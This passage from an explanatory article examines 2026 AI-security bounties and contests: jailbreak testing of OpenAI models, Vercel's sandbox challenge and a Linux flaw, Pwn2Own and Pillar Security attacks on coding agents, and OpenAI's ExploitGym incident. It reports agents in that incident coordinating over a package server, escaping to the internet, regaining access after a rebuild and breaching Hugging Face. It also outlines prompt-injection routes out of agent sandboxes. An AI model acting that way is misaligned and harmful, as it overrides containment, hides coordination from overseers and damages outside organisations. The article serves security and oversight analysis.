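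OpenAI has also published bad results from other tests, so its silence about the bounty results is weaker evidence that they were bad. The GPT-5.6 card reports that the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing so far, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix those specific jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

### The case for secrecy

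A working biology jailbreak is dangerous because anyone who copies it before OpenAI fixes it can use it, and the answers it produces may contain the information the safeguards are meant to withhold. The test questions are also sensitive because they could show an attacker which steps OpenAI's experts consider most important. OpenAI has given similar reasons for withholding other material. It left the biological threat scenarios behind Astra's safeguards out of the system card as possible information hazards, though it shared them with selected outsiders. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI omitted details of attacks on the agent to avoid giving future attackers "a roadmap".

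These are good reasons to keep prompts, answers and questions secret, but much weaker reasons to withhold totals, the effort involved and whether OpenAI fixed the flaws. OpenAI has already released figures of this kind about biology, and they don't reveal how to reproduce any attack. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, 16 researchers with relevant PhDs submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT agent before its release, and 16 of the attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds.

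The GPT-5.6 card gives more detail. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0 per cent of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI added further protections. The card gives these results without revealing the jailbreak method. OpenAI also reported that four private red-teaming organisations had worked for over a month, on biology as well as cybersecurity, and that it had dealt with all their findings before launch, but it did not say how many there were.

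Confirming a success would probably do little to encourage attackers to look for another, because OpenAI already acknowledges in the same card that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model. If a flaw is still open, the company could fix it before releasing the total. Anthropic set a direct precedent by publishing figures on weapons jailbreaks that include successes and partial successes but not the prompts.

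The unpublished results matter because other public evidence covers different questions. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-5.5 before release but did not systematically test how well its safeguards resist jailbreaks. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports that SecureBio therefore remained uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get around the safeguards. The bounty had people work on this question, so even a short summary of the results would have helped.

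Automated scores cannot replace that summary. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, refused only 10.3 per cent of a fixed set of severe biology jailbreaks, compared with 98.2 per cent for Astra. But OpenAI had built the prompts to beat earlier models and ran them without the monitors that protect the public product. In a separate offline test, the GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 94.8 per cent of a set of difficult biology examples. Neither test measures how often a determined person can get past the model and the monitors together, which a bounty on the live product does measure.

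### The public Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty has almost no overlap with its private biology bounties. OpenAI accepts reports of agents that take harmful actions, leaks of its proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and in the announcement OpenAI directs people interested in biology to the private campaigns. Someone outside the private programme who finds a universal biology jailbreak has no assured way to get a reward. OpenAI may consider flaws outside its listed categories case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix.

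OpenAI's public bounty requires an agent hijack to work at least half the time, but the announcements of its biology bounties include no such rule. The rule filters out flukes and gives engineers an attack they can repeat to check a repair. But it also excludes unreliable attacks that reach many people at once. If 10,000 agents read a web page containing planted text that works 5 per cent of the time, the attacker hijacks about 500 of them, yet the success rate is far below OpenAI's threshold.

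Whether a hijack near the threshold passes also depends on the number of trials, which the announcement does not specify. Suppose a reviewer tries each hijack ten times and accepts it if at least five attempts succeed. A hijack with a true success rate of 40 per cent would pass about 37 per cent of the time, while one with a true rate of 60 per cent would fail about 17 per cent of the time, so the reviewer could reject the more dangerous hijack and pay for the other.

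## The Vercel Sandbox challenge and the flaw it found

The Anthropic and OpenAI bounties mostly test the safeguards on a model's answers. In August 2026 the cloud company Vercel ran a bounty to test a sandbox. It offered up to $1 million to researchers who could break out of Vercel Sandbox, a service companies use to run code from AI agents. The researchers attacked the live product, and one of them, Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai, found a serious flaw in Linux, the operating system on the servers underneath the sandbox. Vercel awarded him $50,000.

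Vercel launched the challenge after AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken out of test environments and attacked other companies. According to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*, Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, hoped to bring "transparency to what frontier models can and cannot do". A bounty does this poorly because failed attempts go unrecorded and Vercel paid for breaks whether a person or a model found them.

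Vercel's chief technology officer had already tested the sandbox more directly by having a freely downloadable model with no safeguards attack it. Vercel (2026) reports that the model explored the system it was running on, built a virtual machine to try out its ideas and wrote a fuzzer, a program that feeds malformed input to other software to make it fail, but did not escape. Vercel did not name the model or say how long it ran, so the failure to escape is only weak evidence that the sandbox is secure.

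### How Vercel built the sandbox

Every Linux system has a kernel, the core program that controls memory, files and network traffic. Vercel Sandbox runs a customer's code in a container, a group of programs to which the kernel gives a separate view of the files and network. The container runs inside a microVM, a small virtual machine that acts like a separate computer with its own kernel. The microVM runs on a host, a physical server that Vercel rents from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and that may also run other customers' microVMs.

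Two pieces of software keep the microVMs apart. KVM, part of the host's kernel, uses processor features to separate each virtual machine's memory. Firecracker, an open-source program from Amazon, starts each microVM and gives it simulated devices such as a network card. The host's kernel has to process any data that code in a microVM sends over the network, so a hostile customer can send the kernel carefully chosen data without first escaping from anything.

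The last layer is a firewall on the host. It checks outgoing connections against the customer's list of allowed destinations, and it can add passwords or keys to outgoing requests so that these secrets never enter the microVM. Code inside the sandbox cannot switch the firewall off. Vercel considers this layer as important as the microVM, because an agent that finds one unguarded network path can do damage elsewhere without escaping the microVM.

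### The rules

The challenge ran on HackerOne from 18 August to 1 September 2026, and Vercel said it would close early if the $1 million ran out. Rewards ranged from $1,000 for a minor flaw to $50,000 for one that let an attacker read or change another customer's data. Like most bounties, the challenge paid once per root cause.

Researchers could attack either of two boundaries. They could try to reach or crash the host or another customer's sandbox from inside the microVM. Or they could try to defeat the firewall without breaking out of the microVM, for example by reaching a forbidden destination or retrieving a secret the firewall held.

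Vercel required a live proof of concept and refused to pay for flaws found only by analysing code. This rule spares the triage staff plausible reports of flaws that don't exist, but it also excludes real flaws that nobody managed to exploit in time. Spotting an error in a kernel can be much quicker than building a reliable attack on it, and two weeks is short for both. Vercel also published a list of known types of flaw that it would treat as duplicates, so the product could have more weaknesses than the number of paid findings suggests.

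The researchers had something between closed-box and open-box access. Linux and Firecracker are open source, so anyone could study the code and build a similar system to practise on, but researchers probably had to study Vercel's own firewall and settings from the outside. This may have led them to look for flaws in the shared software more than for mistakes specific to Vercel.

### Why escapes from the container did not count

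Vercel excluded attacks that escaped the container but stayed inside the microVM, because it does not use the container as a security boundary. It includes the container for developers' convenience and designs the rest of the system on the assumption that hostile code already controls everything in the microVM, including the kernel.

Many security researchers share Vercel's low opinion of containers. On an ordinary server, containers share the host's kernel, so one kernel flaw can expose every customer on the machine. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* quotes the security company Depthfirst, which counted 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026. Experts in the article recommend microVMs for untrusted code.

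The exclusion makes sense for Vercel, whose main task is to keep its customers apart, but it could mislead a customer who relies on the container for something else. Suppose a company sells a coding assistant and saves money by running several users' agents in one sandbox, separated only by container features. An agent that got past those features could read other users' files. A researcher who demonstrated this attack would have earned nothing, because all the users belong to a single Vercel customer. The company therefore could not have learned from a lack of winners whether its users were safe from each other.

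The result is even less relevant to someone who runs agents in containers on an ordinary server, where an escape that Vercel ruled out of scope could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

### From "KVM zero-day" to PwnEscape

In early October, Rauch announced that the bounty had confirmed "a KVM zero day", a flaw in KVM that had no fix yet. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* reported Yibelo's claim that an attacker in any guest virtual machine could gain root, or full administrative control, on its host. The award notice described an escape from the microVM to the host that would let the attacker read and change other customers' data and run code in their sandboxes. Neither Vercel nor Yibelo had published technical details yet, so outsiders could not check these claims.

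Later details changed the account of where the flaw was. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* reported that it was in the host kernel's networking code and that KVM itself was not vulnerable. The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2026-99999, and Yibelo named it PwnEscape. In general terms, the host's kernel checked a packet of data from the virtual machine, then altered the packet according to instructions that came with it, but still relied on the earlier check. A packet with misleading instructions could make the kernel send back pieces of the host's memory.

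Gerke reports in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* that kernel developers traced the error to a Linux version from 2008. They accepted a fix on 8 October 2026 and merged it into the main version of Linux on 14 October. Michael Tsirkin, the developer responsible, called the fix an additional safeguard and said a broader check of the data arriving with packets would follow.

The correction matters because operators need to install a new host kernel and restart the host, whereas the first reports might have led them to look for an update to KVM or Firecracker. Customers cannot fix the flaw from inside a virtual machine. A news summary printed beside Linux Magazine's *Working Exploit for a Linux Kernel Flaw Made Public* uses the name PwnEscape but still places the flaw in KVM.

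### What the researchers showed on Vercel's servers

Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that Vercel confirmed a leak of host memory on its production servers, but that Yibelo and his colleagues achieved the full takeover only on machines in their own laboratory.

| Result | Where the researchers showed it | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading about 32 bytes of host memory per packet | Vercel's production servers | Vercel and the researchers |
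| Making controlled changes to the host kernel's memory | Laboratory | The researchers |
| Crashing a host and the virtual machines on it | Apparently the laboratory | The researchers |
| Running code as root on the host | Laboratory, without Firecracker's usual restrictions | The researchers |
| Reading a chosen Vercel customer's data | No public demonstration | Nobody |

The leak alone broke the sandbox, because data crossed from the host into a virtual machine that should never have received it. Each leak was 32 bytes, the length of a common type of encryption key, and the researchers could repeat the attack. At a hypothetical rate of 10,000 packets a second, an attacker would collect more than a gigabyte in an hour. Much of it might be worthless or repeated, because each packet returns whatever is next to it in memory.

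The researchers had good reason to keep the rest of the attack in the laboratory. Their tests crashed a server and every virtual machine on it, and on a production host those machines could have belonged to other customers. As a result, nobody has publicly shown the full takeover working against Vercel's configuration. The award notice lists the consequences of a full escape, and readers could easily mistake these for what happened on Vercel's servers.

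Vercel's rules tied each reward to the greatest impact the researcher could demonstrate, but Vercel did not say in its announcement whether a laboratory demonstration could count. The company may have paid the maximum because it accepted the laboratory work, or because it judged that leaked host memory could contain another customer's data. If the rules had required root access on a production host, Vercel could have called the same research a near miss and reported that nobody had escaped.

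### What made the finding look larger

The laboratory attack was easier than it would be on a properly configured server. iTnews reports that Yibelo ran Firecracker as root and without its jailer, a companion program that removes most of Firecracker's privileges and restricts which files and kernel functions it can use. AWS describes the jailer as a second line of defence in case someone escapes the microVM. Taking control of Firecracker gave the attacker root access in the demonstration, but would have given far fewer privileges with the jailer on.

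However, the jailer might not have stopped a determined attacker, because it depends on the host's kernel to enforce its restrictions, and the researchers say they could change parts of that kernel's memory. The jailer has also had flaws of its own. AWS's January bulletin, *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), describes one that could let an attacker overwrite files on the host. The jailer's absence from the laboratory setup is a good reason to doubt that the published attack would work unchanged on a production system, but a weaker reason to think such systems were safe. Vercel's description of its sandbox doesn't mention the jailer, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the laboratory matched Vercel's system.

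AWS said in a 15 October bulletin quoted by iTnews that its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were not affected, although some early coverage also suggested that most of the cloud was open to attack. EC2 rents out virtual machines and whole servers, while Lambda and Fargate run customers' code without a server for them to manage. Yibelo described PwnEscape as an escape "across multiple hypervisors" (software that runs virtual machines), but his team demonstrated it on KVM.

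The headlines gave less attention to what an attacker needs. Cybernews wrote that an attacker only has to send malformed packets from inside a virtual machine and needs no privileges. As Gerke points out, the attacker must still be able to run code in a virtual machine on the target host, so a stranger cannot attack just any Linux server over the internet. This requirement is a substantial obstacle for most company servers, but it does not protect Vercel Sandbox, because the product is designed to run strangers' code.

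The disagreement over severity comes from the same question. The Linux kernel's vulnerability team scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical. Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE gave it 8.8, or important, because they assumed that the attacker needs some privileges inside the virtual machine. The lower score doesn't mean less risk for a sandbox operator whose customers already have those privileges. Both scores rate the flaw itself and don't measure how far the researchers got on Vercel's servers.

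### What made it look smaller

PwnEscape was a problem for many operators besides Vercel because it was in a component they share. According to Desde Linux's *PwnEscape*, which relays the researchers' account, the flaw did not come from any mistake in Vercel's configuration, and Vercel notified other affected suppliers. AWS listed kernel versions from 4.4 to 6.18 as affected. In *CVE-2026-99999*, the hosting company ITLDC advised operators to check every Linux host that runs customers' virtual machines, whichever management software they use.

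Vercel's host kernel was vulnerable even though AWS had said that EC2 was unaffected. Vercel's hosts are "bare-metal" EC2 servers, where the customer gets the whole machine and is responsible for the operating system, so AWS's statement did not cover their kernel. Other companies that run their own virtual machines on rented servers could have been in the same position, and might have done nothing after reading the AWS bulletin quickly.

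Fixes also reached operators at different speeds. Amazon Linux, Debian and Proxmox released new kernels during October, and Red Hat did so for some of its products. SUSE and Ubuntu were still working on theirs at the end of the month. Among German hosting companies, Netcup began restarting its hosts with the fix, while Hetzner put a temporary filter in place, according to Clubic. The risk to customers renting virtual machines depended on what their hosting company chose to do.

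The lack of technical details offered little protection, although Cybernews thought in its early coverage that it would limit the immediate danger. Adel Ka, who leads detection and response at Perplexity AI, claimed to have rediscovered the flaw in under two hours using a screenshot of the bounty, an AI assistant and a one-word hint. Yibelo replied that the search had become much easier once developers were discussing the problem on public mailing lists. Either way, other people could find the flaw before many operators had a fix. Nobody has publicly confirmed a malicious attack that used it.

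### The results Vercel has not reported

Vercel promised to triage reports for up to a month after the contest and then publish an account of the techniques and fixes. Rauch also said the company would share its findings with the wider community, according to The Stack's *Vercel puts 1m on the table for hackers to escape its sandbox*. Press coverage of PwnEscape through the end of October cites no such account and gives no totals for the challenge. Vercel may be waiting for more operators to install the kernel fix, though that would justify withholding the techniques but not the number of reports.

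Vercel never explicitly promised to publish totals, so even a complete account of the techniques and fixes might omit them. Without knowing how many researchers tried and how many succeeded, nobody outside Vercel can judge how hard the sandbox was to break. Yibelo may have been the only person to succeed among thousands of capable researchers, or one of a dozen winners in a small field. The only payment that Vercel has publicly linked to PwnEscape is 5 per cent of the $1 million on offer. The rest may have gone unclaimed, or some of it may have gone to researchers whose findings Vercel has not announced.

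The biggest gap in the October coverage is that it includes no result for the firewall, which Vercel made one of the two boundaries under test. Vercel had argued before the contest that an agent needs only one overlooked network path. PwnEscape used the network, but it attacked the host's kernel rather than bypassing the customer's list of permitted destinations. A company that wants to stop an agent from sending its files to a stranger therefore knows no more about that risk than it did in August.

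It would also help to know how many reports Vercel rejected and why. Rejected reports of container escapes would be useful to customers who rely on the container, even though they would not change Vercel's result. If many of the rejected reports described flaws that Vercel had already listed as known, customers could reasonably ask when it planned to fix them.

Vercel's handling of PwnEscape is similarly hard to assess. The researchers praised the company for quickly protecting its customers and coordinating the fixes. They were well placed to judge its response, but they had also just won its top prize. A short timeline would settle the matter if it included when Yibelo reported the flaw, when Vercel blocked the attack on its own servers, and whether the company had looked for signs of earlier use.

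### The dispute over the award

Vercel paid Yibelo the maximum under its published rules, and many security professionals thought it was far too little. Cybernews quotes one engineer who said the flaw would sell for $1 million on the underground market and another person who called the award "daylight robbery". The $1 million figure comes from a social media comment and isn't based on a sale. A better comparison is the $250,000 Google paid three months earlier for another flaw that let a virtual machine attack its host.

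The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had found that flaw, known as Januscape, and entered it in kvmCTF, Google's bounty for KVM. Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* explains that Google provides a laboratory where participants use their attacks to obtain "flags" as proof that the attacks worked. This lets a researcher carry out the whole attack on the organiser's system without endangering customers. Vercel's announcement described no equivalent, which is partly why the evidence for the full PwnEscape takeover comes from the researchers' own laboratory work.

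Judged by the number of operators at risk, PwnEscape is arguably worth more than Januscape. Хакер's *Linux-уязвимость Januscape позволяет атаковать хост из гостевой VM* (2026) reports that Januscape requires nested virtualisation, an optional feature for running one virtual machine inside another. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told SC Media, in *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*, that most standard deployments never use the vulnerable code. PwnEscape, by contrast, affects the ordinary processing of network traffic from a virtual machine. Severity scores don't help compare them, because *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) reports Januscape scores ranging from 7.8 to 9.3.

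But the two programmes paid for different things. Google's covers flaws in KVM, and PwnEscape turned out not to be one, so Google might have refused it. The comparison looked closer in early October, when everyone still believed that Yibelo had broken KVM. Vercel was paying to secure a single product and based its rewards on the harm to its own customers. Its published reward levels included nothing extra for a flaw that also exposed other companies.

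Malte Ubl, Vercel's chief technology officer, accepted that this was a problem. He suggested a fund to reward researchers whose findings affect everybody, from the largest cloud companies to the AI developers. Yibelo welcomed the idea and said many talented researchers don't bother to report flaws under the present system. With such a fund, Vercel could have paid $50,000 for the break in its sandbox, and the other operators who needed the new kernel could have added to the reward.

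## Contests and disclosures on coding-agent sandboxes

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read a project's files, edit them and run commands. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the code editor Cursor can all do this on a developer's own computer. Vercel's virtual machines keep its customers apart, but an agent on a laptop works beside things an attacker wants, such as source code, keys to other servers, cloud passwords and the right to publish software under the developer's name.

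The main danger is prompt injection, which OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers. An agent may read instructions planted in a web page or a file from a downloaded project and follow them as if the developer had typed them. A sandbox limits the damage by restricting the commands the agent runs. These commands can usually change files inside the project folder but not elsewhere on the computer. Many agents also ask the developer to approve commands that are not on a list of safe ones.

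### Why programs outside the sandbox read the agent's files

A developer needs to use the files an agent has repaired, so the editor, version-control software and testing tools open them in the project folder. These tools run outside the sandbox with the developer's full permissions, and some project files are settings that determine which other programs the tools start. This was less of a problem when people wrote the settings and colleagues reviewed them, but now an agent can write them after reading a malicious page.

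Suppose the sandbox stops an agent from opening the developer's private keys but lets it edit the file that names the program for running tests. The next time the testing tool starts, it runs whatever program the agent chose, and that program can read the keys even though the agent has not broken any of the sandbox's rules.

Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, divide the sandbox boundary into three layers: what the agent can run, what it can write, and what other programs later do with those files. They work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI agents. A test that monitors only the agent covers the first two layers but misses the third.

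### The rules at Pwn2Own Berlin

Pwn2Own is a contest in which researchers attack products live. The security company Trend Micro runs it through its bug bounty programme, the Zero Day Initiative. The Berlin edition of 14 to 16 May 2026 was the first to include coding agents as targets, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026).

The Zero Day Initiative's rules required an attack on a coding agent to start from something the contestant controlled, such as a web page, code repository or media file, that the agent encountered in a common kind of use. The attack then had to run code of the contestant's choice and act outside the agent's sandbox and permission limits. The agents ran with their default settings and sandboxes on Windows or macOS. Each contestant had three ten-minute tries, all within half an hour. The top prize was $40,000 for Codex or Claude Code and $30,000 for Cursor.

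The rules excluded jailbreaks that cross no security boundary, flaws that appear only with permission checks off, and add-ons that don't come with the agent. So a developer who has turned off the approval prompts or installed such an add-on learns little from the contest about their own setup. But the rules allowed entries that required the user to interact with the agent several times, so some of the winning attacks may need more cooperation from a victim than the word "exploited" suggests.

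### Ten working attacks and five new ones

*Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026), which gives the contest's schedule and daily results, lists eleven entries against coding agents, all of which went ahead. An entry was a success if the attack worked and used flaws that neither the vendor nor the organiser already knew about. Pwn2Own calls an attack that worked but used already known flaws a collision.

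| | Codex | Claude Code | Cursor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Successes | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Collisions | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Failures | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attacks that worked | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Prize money | $90,000 | $70,000 | $45,000 | $205,000 |

(The results for the second day list one of the Claude Code entries as "Claude Desktop". The table follows the schedule.)

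Claude Code had either the best or the worst result, depending on the measure, because every attack on it worked but none scored as a full success. For users, it matters more that the attacks worked, because a known flaw that still works gives an attacker the same access as a new one. On the first day, Childs reported that Anthropic already knew of the flaw that Viettel Cyber Security used. Anthropic may have been preparing a fix, but the results don't include the date it learned of the flaw.

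The number of "new" flaws also depends on whether they had to be new to the vendor or to the organiser. Five entries used flaws that were certainly new to the vendors, while as many as nine may have used flaws new to the organiser. Two of the five collisions involved flaws that the vendor knew about but the organiser may not have, and the results for two more don't make clear who knew. Childs reported a match with an earlier attempt in the contest only for the fifth, Compass Security's attack on Claude Code.

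Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) gives a slightly different account, in which two of the Claude Code collisions matched flaws from earlier in the contest. It also names STARLabs instead of Compass as the second team to beat Cursor, which conflicts with the schedule and the results.

A more important disagreement is over whether the three successful Codex exploits were related. Security Affairs' *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, Day Three* (2026) concluded that they used different techniques and so pointed to a broad problem. Trend Micro's author, who helped disclose some of the AI flaws and was better placed to judge, described the Codex bugs as similar and the general idea behind them as already known. If the bugs were variations on one weakness, a bounty that pays once per root cause might have paid for fewer than three.

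Across the whole event, contestants demonstrated 47 previously unknown flaws and won $1,298,250. Those totals include products such as Windows, Microsoft Exchange and web browsers, and coding agents accounted for only about 16 per cent of the money. The prizes also do not measure how new or serious each flaw was. In *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*, Childs (2026) explained that a random draw sets the order of attempts and that later rounds pay less. Sina Kheirkhah earned $20,000 in the second round for a new flaw in Codex, the same amount Viettel earned for an already known flaw in Claude Code.

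### What the failed attempt was worth

The one failure was an attack on Codex by Le Duc Anh Vu of Viettel, who could not get it working in the time allowed. Compass, scheduled two and a half hours later, beat the same product. Three more entrants had working attacks on Codex by the end of the contest, and Vu beat Cursor the next day. If Vu had been the only entrant against Codex, the contest would have recorded no successful attack on it.

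The half-hour limit applies to the demonstration, and teams may spend weeks beforehand searching for a flaw. Security Affairs' *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, Day Two* (2026) attributes failures among well-prepared teams to live conditions and strict timing. Trend Micro adds that frequent product updates can break a finished attack just before the contest. An update might remove the flaw, or it might only move something the attack relied on, which the attacker could fix with another afternoon of work.

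Chance also affects the results, since an attack that works 40 per cent of the time would fail three independent tries in a row about 22 per cent of the time (0.6³ ≈ 0.22).

The ten successes in eleven attempts are no better as a measure of how easily agents break, because people usually enter Pwn2Own when they already have an attack, and those who searched and found nothing don't enter. According to Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026), the contest also ran out of slots for the first time in its 19 years, and some of the researchers it turned away published their flaws elsewhere. The official count therefore leaves out flaws that people had ready in May.

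The organiser capped entries at 80 for the next contest, in Ireland in October. Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*, also announced that entrants must have earned at least $15,000 in total from the Zero Day Initiative, with room for up to ten newcomers. Coding agents remained on the list of targets. On the first day Ikotas Labs, whose Satoki Tsuji had exploited Codex in Berlin, did so again with a single flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (2026). The contest ended with 98 flaws and $1,262,000 in prizes, Heute's *Hacker knacken Handys und kassieren 1,2 Millionen* reports. That is twice as many flaws as in Berlin, but the targets included phones, printers and smart-home devices, so the increase is not evidence that coding agents had become less secure.

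### Pillar Security's seven disclosures

On 20 July 2026, Pillar began publishing one flaw a day from several months of research on Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Its overview includes the vendors' responses.

| Weakness | Product | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| A tool outside the sandbox ran a program the agent had altered | Cursor | Fixed, with a public advisory |
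| Version-control settings got past rules based on file names | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Project settings started commands outside the sandbox | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0.0, with a public advisory |
| The editor later ran a task the agent had written | Antigravity | Accepted as valid, but downgraded |
| A list of safe commands checked their names and ignored their options | Codex | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a high-severity bounty |
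| The agent could reach a more powerful program already running on the computer | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Fixed, with one advisory |
| The sandbox's rules blocked too little | Antigravity | Accepted as valid, but downgraded |

The total of seven depends on how the issues are counted. Counting by product gives nine, because one issue affected three products. Pillar lists a single advisory for that issue, so it is unclear whether each of the three vendors made its own fix. Pillar lists no fix for either Antigravity issue.

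In *Our Week of Sandbox Escapes Had Seven Real World Examples*, Karliner (2026) calls all seven "working escapes". Cohen and colleagues write more carefully of "sandbox escapes and boundary bypasses" and say that in almost every case the agent did not need to break the sandbox directly. In the first four rows of the table, the agent wrote files and a trusted program then acted on them.

The last row is the clearest exception. Antigravity's sandbox on macOS allowed everything by default except a list of dangerous operations, so an attacker needed to find only one dangerous operation missing from the list. A test that counted only failures of the sandbox's own rules might have recorded this finding and left out the other six, although all seven let an agent cause something that its restrictions should have prevented.

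Pillar sells a product that monitors what trusted programs do with an agent's files, so it has a commercial interest in these results. The vendors fixed five of the seven flaws and accepted the other two as valid, so the flaws are real. Pillar's broader claim, that most sandbox designs have not caught up with agents, has weaker support because Pillar chose the products itself and did not publish how many of its attacks failed.

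The fixes removed specific flaws but left others. Cursor 3.0, released on 2 April, fixed at least two of Pillar's issues. According to The Hacker News (2026), the release also fixed DuneSlide, a pair of flaws that let an attacker use prompt injection to escape Cursor's sandbox. Six weeks later, two teams in Berlin beat Cursor using previously unreported flaws.

### Where a vendor draws the line

Google and Pillar agreed that the two Antigravity flaws existed but disagreed about how much they mattered. Google praised the reports as "of exceptional quality" but lowered its rating of the flaws because it considered them difficult to exploit. Google explained that to exploit the flaw in the sandbox's rules, an attacker would have to deceive the developer or get them to trust a project containing hidden instructions. Cohen and colleagues consider this ordinary, since coding agents read other people's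 documentation, bug reports and code all day.

Other flaws have been rated more severe. OpenAI paid Pillar a high-severity bounty for the Codex flaw, and the two DuneSlide flaws score 9.8 out of 10 even though an attack on them starts with prompt injection. The ratings may differ because the flaws do, but they also depend partly on how easily each vendor thinks a developer can be fooled. Ranking products by their number of severe flaws would therefore partly reflect the vendors' views on that question.

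A vendor does have to limit which harms count as flaws in its product. Building and testing software means running the project's code, so if every harm from a project the developer had agreed to trust counted as a flaw, the editor's vendor would be responsible for every malicious build script. No vendor can secure all the other programs on a customer's computer. An agent that could never change a project's settings also could not do routine jobs such as adding a test.

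Pwn2Own similarly excludes "exploitation of intended functionality" but includes flaws in native tools that the agent relies on. The organiser decides during registration which tools those are. Depending on that decision, Pillar's flaw involving a more powerful program on the same computer could have been in or out of scope.

A stolen key harms the developer just as much whether or not the vendor counts the flaw. Consent is also a weak basis for deciding which flaws count. A developer who trusts a project has agreed only to the files present at the time, and the agent may later write new ones under the influence of a web page the developer never saw. Trend Micro found a related weakness in all three coding agents at Pwn2Own, in that they ask users to accept risks they may not be able to judge.

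Cohen and colleagues recommend that agents get explicit approval before changing settings that make other programs run. This would catch some attacks, but it would also add prompts of the kind that Trend Micro doubts users can judge. They also propose running the helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent wherever possible. This relies less on the developer's judgement, but some tools would stop working without access to the rest of the computer. The vendor would have to decide which ones to exempt.

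## The 2026 escapes from cyber evaluations compared with what had been tested

Most of the flaws that Pillar Security reported let a coding agent use a trusted program outside its sandbox to do something the agent could not. In July 2026, a weakness of this kind let OpenAI's agents out of an internal test environment, and they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also attacked real organisations during cyber evaluations. Outsiders had spent months testing these developers' safeguards and products, but they had mostly not tested the parts that failed.

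### The package server at OpenAI

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a given weakness in a program into a working attack. The agents had no direct internet access, but they needed to install software, so OpenAI let them request packages from an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory. The server could fetch files from outside, which made it a possible route to the internet. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) nevertheless called the environment "highly isolated".

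According to OpenAI's August technical report, the trouble began in the spring. On 12 May, an agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but others found the note and added their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. On 26 June, they gained administrator control of the server. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious scanning. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

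The agents' activity brought down the server on 4 July. Responders found the intrusion, rebuilt the server, blocked the routes they knew about and let cyber evaluations resume on 7 July. Less than 48 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet through it again, using a different, previously unknown flaw.

The agents then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. From 11 to 13 July, they combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production workers, which process datasets. They also gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

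The sandbox also failed, but this mattered less. On 9 July, two agents separately took full control of the virtual machines that held their sandboxes. When one tried to reach the internet from there, OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it went through the package server instead. A stronger sandbox would not have been enough to keep agents offline, because agents had already used the server to reach the internet on 8 July.

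Two further incidents at OpenAI became known on 19 July. In one, agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to take over the machine hosting their environment and move into connected systems. In the other, agents running a different internal model regained administrator access to the package server with keys and code that earlier agents had left there.

### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They published a joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Redwood's post of the same name (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the report.

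The investigation was itself a limited-scope probe. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security compromise went, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and fixes were adequate. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, so the investigators did not examine the warnings in May or the incidents of 19 July. Nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. The report is good evidence of how the agents behaved, but not of whether OpenAI's containment is now sound.

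Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The participation rate depends heavily on which agents are counted. The 700 were at most about 3.5 per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, but among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined.

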